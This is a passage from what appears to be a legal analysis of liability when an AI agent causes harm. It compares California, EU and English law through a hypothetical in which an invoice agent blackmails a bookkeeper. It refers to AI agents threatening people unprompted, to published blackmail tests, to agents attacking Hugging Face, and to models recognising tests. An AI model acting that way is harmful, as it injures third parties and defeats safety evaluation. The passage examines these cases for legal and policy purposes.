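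Carmakers' record is less encouraging. In 2014, an inquiry commissioned by General Motors into a deadly ignition-switch defect found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla long maintained that it did not have the data showing what caused the crash. According to Rane, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover it, and won a verdict of $329 million. Both examples suggest that liability affects what companies write down and hand over, but its effect on whether they test is less clear.

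### What companies can keep out of court

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think it would probably cover red-teaming that a lawyer directs to advise on compliance, though no court had ruled on this when they wrote. They recommend that separate teams run the business tests and the legal tests. The retailer Target split its investigation of a data breach this way, and the court treated the lawyers' part as privileged.

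The privilege has three large gaps. Routine business testing does not become privileged just because a lawyer takes part. Opposing lawyers can still question employees about facts they learned from a privileged report. And a company that discloses even a summary may lose protection for the documents behind it. Because a developer that puts a blackmail result in its system card may have to hand over the rest of the file, privilege encourages companies to test in secret.

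The work-product rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Developers test models before release mainly to improve them, so the rule will rarely apply to their results. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different if it had not expected lawsuits.

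Some companies have asked courts to recognize a privilege for honest self-criticism, known as the self-critical-analysis privilege. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington shielded the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. Most judges have been unwilling to extend the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to routine safety reviews on a ship, reasoning that companies already have many reasons to conduct such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. Testing an AI for blackmail before release looks more like the ship's reviews than the hospital's. Legislatures have since given hospitals firmer protection by statute, and could do the same for AI developers.

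Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if the developer retrained its model after the bookkeeper's injury, she could not use the retraining to prove negligence or a defect. She could use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer model was feasible, if the developer disputed that. The rule does not cover retraining that came before her injury, even if an earlier victim's complaint prompted it. Many courts also let plaintiffs use a company's investigation of an accident, as distinct from the repair that followed. California's own rule is narrower, because the state's highest court decided in 1974 that it does not apply to strict product liability.

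### Making every developer disclose

If the law makes every developer publish its test results, a developer that publishes is no worse off than its rivals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act partly do this for developers of the most powerful models. Both laws' main obligations apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

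| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
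| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law would have helped the bookkeeper much. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Blackmailing one person at a time falls well below that threshold, so developers report blackmail tests largely by choice. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess risks but doesn't prescribe particular tests. Victims cannot sue for violations of either law.

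The reporting rules have gaps even for large incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials found the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. KQED points to the harm requirement and an exclusion for safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Reports also go to the state, not the public, so they would not warn a deployer. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

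Congress could also suspend these laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members proposed a draft bill in June 2026 that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

### Immunity in return for testing or safety plans

Haykel calls immunity the "carrot" for companies that accept audits and disclosure, since their victims cannot sue them. The aim is to learn about dangers before they hurt anyone.

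Illinois considered a version of this in 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, adds that a developer could qualify instead by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The protection would end if federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

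OpenAI supported the bill. Its threshold for critical harm was death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to a Wired report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The bookkeeper could therefore still have sued. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February, and PPC Land reports that it faced a committee deadline in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and it is not known to have passed.

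Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but would not give them immunity. It would also make them liable when a model causes a child severe emotional distress. That provision wouldn't help an adult like the bookkeeper, but it shows that a legislature can create liability for distress.

#### The case for immunity and the case against

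The best argument for immunity is that a published test helps people who did not pay for it. Rivals learned what to look for from Anthropic's blackmail results, and deployers learned what to guard against, but Anthropic paid for the research and took on the legal risk. In the earlier calculation, testing is worthwhile once victims' chance of winning against an untested developer reaches a threshold, which can be as high as 52%. Immunity for the harm that remains after a fix would lower that threshold to 27%, so companies would run some tests they now avoid.

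But if testing and publication alone earned the immunity, the developer in that example would have no legal reason to spend $2 million on the fix. The public would know how the model hurts people, but nobody would have to compensate the people it hurts. SB 3444 requires even less, since a developer can publish a safety protocol even if its tests are poor. California already requires the largest developers to publish much of this, so Illinois would be giving up its residents' claims for very little in return. Even well-designed immunity gives the public better information at victims' expense, unless the state compensates them in some other way.

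#### The federal dispute

An early federal proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, would protect developers from liability if they publish a model card and the model's main design instructions. The protection applies when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the model in their work, and it doesn't cover recklessness by the developer. The bill is not known to have passed, and it would not apply when a small business uses an AI agent to collect invoices.

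In October 2026 the Trump administration seemed to be moving the other way. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes it as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. The White House's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

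A month later the task force reportedly changed its approach. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials worried that existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This kind of immunity is the most defensible because the government gives up its own penalties without limiting victims' claims.

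Several members of Congress want more liability. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bookkeeper is a third party, so Trahan's draft fits her case more closely. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are also preparing bills that would require independent testing and address companies' liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

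### A presumption against companies that did not test

A court or legislature could instead make it legally riskier for a company not to test. If a company had not run tests that a reasonable company would have run, the jury would presume that the tests would have revealed the danger unless the company proved otherwise. This is narrower than Rane's presumptions, but it follows the same principle that the party best able to get the information should bear the risk of not having it.

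A presumption against developers that had not tested their models would help the bookkeeper with the hardest part of her proof, especially if the developer had deleted the old model. It would also strengthen the incentive to test without reducing anyone's compensation. In the earlier example, if the presumption raised victims' chance of winning against such a developer from 40% to 60%, testing would be worthwhile even if the test records were certain to be used successfully in court.

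It is hard to decide how much testing is enough. A developer could run a few easy scenarios, find nothing and claim to have rebutted the presumption, so judges would need to ask how closely the tests resembled real use and whether anyone had left out bad results. They would also have to expect less from small developers, since a hobbyist connecting an agent to a mailbox can't run 700 simulations first, as a company selling debt-collection agents to 100,000 businesses can.

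## What legislation already settles

Legislators have answered some questions that courts have not yet reached. California has abolished one defence. From December 9, 2026, European Union rules will make software producers liable without fault for certain injuries, including psychiatric illness. Britain is still consulting on a similar change, and Congress is not known to have passed an AI liability statute.

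### California's ban on blaming the agent

California's AB 316, which a public interest law group cited in its suit over the Hugging Face attack, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those words cover all three companies in the invoice case. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which includes an agent that writes and sends emails.

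Under the statute, defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. Senators made late changes on September 2, 2025, to clarify the bill's effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents, but LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

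In the invoice case, the deployer could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the threat on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected a threat. The developer could argue that the deployer's instructions produced the email and that the deployer should bear most of the fault.

The barred argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones because the same log can support both. A log showing that the agent devised the threat unprompted is evidence that nobody expected the threat, but it may also lead jurors to blame the software. A judge could admit the log and tell the jury that the agent's independence is not in itself an excuse. No court is known to have drawn the line between these arguments yet.

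Under the rule on shared fault, the bookkeeper would lose $60,000 of her $300,000 in non-economic damages if a jury could assign 20% of the fault to the agent, because each defendant pays only its own share of those damages and the agent can pay nothing. The statute refers to the fault of any other "person or entity", and a defendant might argue that an agent is an entity. Courts will probably reject that reading because it would bring back the defence the legislature abolished.

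Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* rightly calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law gives the bookkeeper no new claim. She must still prove carelessness or a defect, and persuade a court that someone owed her a duty not to cause psychiatric harm.

### The European Union's new product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected that date in May from one day later in the original text. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

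This could exclude the bookkeeper if the deployer began selling its agent in 2025, but software changes after release. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles, treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the date of the update. Unless safety rules set another threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Replacing the agent's model might meet that test, but a routine upgrade the deployer had planned for would not.

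#### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software is a product under the directive even if customers only use it online, so European courts do not face the question that *Garcia* left open in the United States. But information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a threatening email is only information, like the text of an e-book. The bookkeeper could reply that she is complaining about software that searched a mailbox, selected her and sent the threat. Her argument is stronger, because under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution".

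A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on someone else's. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell an agent under their own brand. The deployer would be the manufacturer of the invoice agent and liable for defects in the model it built in. The developer would be liable as the manufacturer of a component if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If the developer is outside the EU, the bookkeeper can also sue whoever imported the model or represents the developer there.

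The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the deployer's design or from instructions the deployer gave the developer. The same expert comparison would help here as in an American case, but here the developer bears the burden of proof.

The small business only used the agent, so the bookkeeper would have to sue the business under other national or EU law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

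#### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer should have foreseen her injury, so the dispute over how broadly to describe the harm matters much less. According to the recitals, a company whose product can start behaving in unexpected ways is still liable for the resulting harm, so a developer gains little by arguing that nobody can predict what a model will do.

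A system card does not protect the developer either, because the recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the bookkeeper could not prove a defect just by showing that the developer later released a better-behaved model.

She would have to prove the defect, her illness and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A published blackmail result would help her show that her claim is plausible. The developer might then have to compile its test records into a form she can understand. If it refuses to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective.

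The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. A company that runs its blackmail tests through in-house lawyers to keep them out of American courts might therefore have to produce them in a European court.

The court also presumes a defect in these situations:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
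- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect is likely.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. Invoicing software that blackmails someone looks like another. If courts agree, the bookkeeper would already have much of what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to give her. The deployer could rebut the presumption, for instance with logs showing that a person had prompted the threat.

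If she relied instead on the complexity of the technology, she would not have to explain how the model works. The court can presume causation on the same ground. It must also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect, but the recitals base that presumption mainly on similar cases, and courts have seen almost none involving agents. She would be wise to bring good medical evidence.

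#### Whether a blackmail test defeats the state-of-knowledge defence

Under the directive's development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A published blackmail test matters more to this defence than to any other part of the directive.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company had it. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore cannot rely only on what researchers knew at release.

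The developer in the invoice case has almost no chance of using this defence, because its own staff found the tendency nine months before the threat. A rival that never ran the test would be in nearly as weak a position. The defence depends on what was discoverable, and Anthropic's scenarios had been public since June 2025, so the rival would have to prove that similar tests on its own model would not have revealed the tendency.

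The developer's best reply is that this was a different defect. The invoice agent faced neither of the pressures used in the published tests, so the developer could argue that nobody knew a model might threaten a stranger over an unpaid invoice. This is the earlier argument about levels of generality, but it is harder to make here because the developer must show that the tendency was undiscoverable, not merely that nobody had discovered it. Anyone who could build the published scenario could also have tested for this tendency by replacing the executive with a bookkeeper who refused to pay.

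*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 rules, supports the same conclusion. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that donated blood could carry the virus but had no way to tell which bags did. The High Court rejected the defence because the danger was known. By that reasoning, a developer that knows its model can make threats cannot use the defence on the ground that it could not predict which mailbox would prompt one. The decision does not bind courts in the EU.

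The defence would be more plausible if the model had recognised every test and behaved well in all of them. But the developer would still need to prove that no accessible method could have overcome this problem, and researchers had already reported that models sometimes recognise tests.

A published blackmail test therefore probably defeats the defence in a case like the bookkeeper's, even if such threats are rare, because the defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on the cost of precautions. Rarity might still help the developer argue that its model was as safe as the public could expect. The test is weaker evidence in negligence, where the developer can point out that nobody knows how often agents make threats.

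Member states can remove or narrow the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

#### Which harms the directive covers

The directive covers death, personal injury, some property damage and the loss of data not used for work. Psychological harm counts if a doctor certifies a recognised condition that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. Every member state must therefore let the bookkeeper recover her $100,000 in lost wages and treatment costs, but national law determines whether she receives anything for suffering, and how much.

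Pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. Someone who pays an agent's blackmail demand from their savings but does not fall ill would have no claim. Shambaugh would have no claim for the damage to his reputation either.

Data protection law, which the directive leaves untouched, fills part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim compensation, including for distress, when a company unlawfully uses their personal data. The GDPR gives health information extra protection. The bookkeeper could argue that the small business had no right to use information about her treatment to collect a debt. This may be her most promising claim against the business. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that such claims need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, but awards for distress alone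 are often small. Britain has kept similar rules.

If the developer and the deployer are both liable under the directive, she can collect the full compensation from either. Neither carelessness by the small business nor a clause in anyone's contract reduces what they owe her. In the earlier Californian example, she lost $45,000 because the small business could not pay its share, but under the directive she would lose nothing if it were insolvent.

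#### How far member states have got

A directive binds governments and does not directly impose duties on private companies, so the bookkeeper needs a national law that implements it. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

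Germany has since passed a product liability bill. Hausding (2026) announced the parliamentary vote for October 8 in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill passed that week. The new rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is late, and Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government had still not put a bill before parliament on December 4.

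In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An injured person may also be able to sue the state for its delay. But a bookkeeper in Vienna could not enforce the directive itself against the deployer, while one in Munich could rely on the new German law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. Those rules might have helped people sue operators, whom the product directive mostly leaves out. National negligence law, which differs between countries, still governs fault-based claims.

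In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to another Socialist, Brando Benifei, about the gaps it left. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Such a law might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which came from agents OpenAI was still testing. The product directive applies only if a company has placed the product on the market or put it into service.

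Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI, but it cannot replace a liability law because it does not give injured people a right to damages. It can help them indirectly, because a court may presume that a product that breaches the Act's mandatory safety requirements is defective under the product directive. The Commission is not known to have proposed a replacement liability law.

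### Britain

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 describes existing law and does not change it. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the statement mainly concludes that English law can resolve most disputes about AI without special legislation. It does not bind judges, but it may influence them. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

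The panel's view of developers could help the bookkeeper. English law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from harm by a third party, but it makes an exception for someone who creates a source of danger. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that developers may be liable on that basis. But the exception mainly concerns physical danger and does not remove the limits on claims for psychiatric illness. If the small business had to compensate her, it might recover some of the money from a developer that was also at fault, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) discusses. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Law Society supported the panel's findings, but that some uncertainties need the government's attention.

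Product liability is the main gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and whether it covers software that customers use online is doubtful. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on October 8, 2026. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its provisional proposals:

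- The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, however companies supply them.
- Courts could presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty over evidence.
- A new framework would govern compensation for psychiatric harm.
- The existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products.

These proposals resemble the EU's rules but are far from becoming law. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a bookkeeper in Belfast could eventually have a better claim than one in London.

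An older English statute, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, might help someone whom an agent threatens more than once. A victim can recover damages for anxiety without proving a psychiatric illness. The defendant need not have intended harassment if it ought to have known that its conduct amounted to harassment. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer kept receiving unjustified bills and threatening letters. British Gas argued that a computer had generated them, but the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim, observing that people are responsible for what a computer sends. The statute requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two incidents directed at the same person. The bookkeeper received only one email, but she might have had a claim if the agent had also sent her a reminder on Thursday.

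### Federal law in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable in narrower circumstances, mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. Under the bill, the bookkeeper would not have to argue that a model is a product. The bill is not known to have passed, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

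Other proposals would restrict state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws aimed at AI development for three years, but it is not known to have become law.

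Even if Congress enacted that draft, AB 316 might survive, because it applies to people who use AI as well as those who develop it, and it only removes an argument from ordinary lawsuits. A developer would argue that the statute still targets development when someone uses it against a developer. The bookkeeper's underlying negligence claim is more likely to survive, because negligence law is much older than AI and applies to every industry.

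Federal debt-collection law does not help her. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits harassment and threats, but it covers consumers' personal debts, not invoices between businesses.

### The invoice case in California, the EU and England

The table assumes the deployer first supplied the agent after December 8, 2026, and the EU country has put the directive into national law. The last row divides fault as before, with 50% to the developer, 35% to the deployer and 15% to a small business that cannot pay. It assumes she wins against all three in California and England, and against the developer and deployer in the EU. Courts in Europe usually award much less for suffering than the $300,000 in the American example.

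| Question | California | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a defence that the agent acted on its own? | No, under AB 316 | No | Probably not, if acts of that kind were foreseeable |
| Is the agent a product? | Undecided | Yes | Doubtful |
| Must she prove carelessness? | Yes, unless a product claim succeeds | Not against the developer or deployer | Yes, in negligence |
| Does her psychiatric illness count? | Only if a defendant owed her a duty | Yes | Only if a defendant owed her a duty |
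| How does the blackmail test help her? | It shows that the developer knew of the danger | It probably also defeats the state-of-knowledge defence | It shows that the developer knew of the danger |
| What could she collect? | $355,000 | $100,000, plus any national award for suffering | $100,000, plus an English award for suffering |
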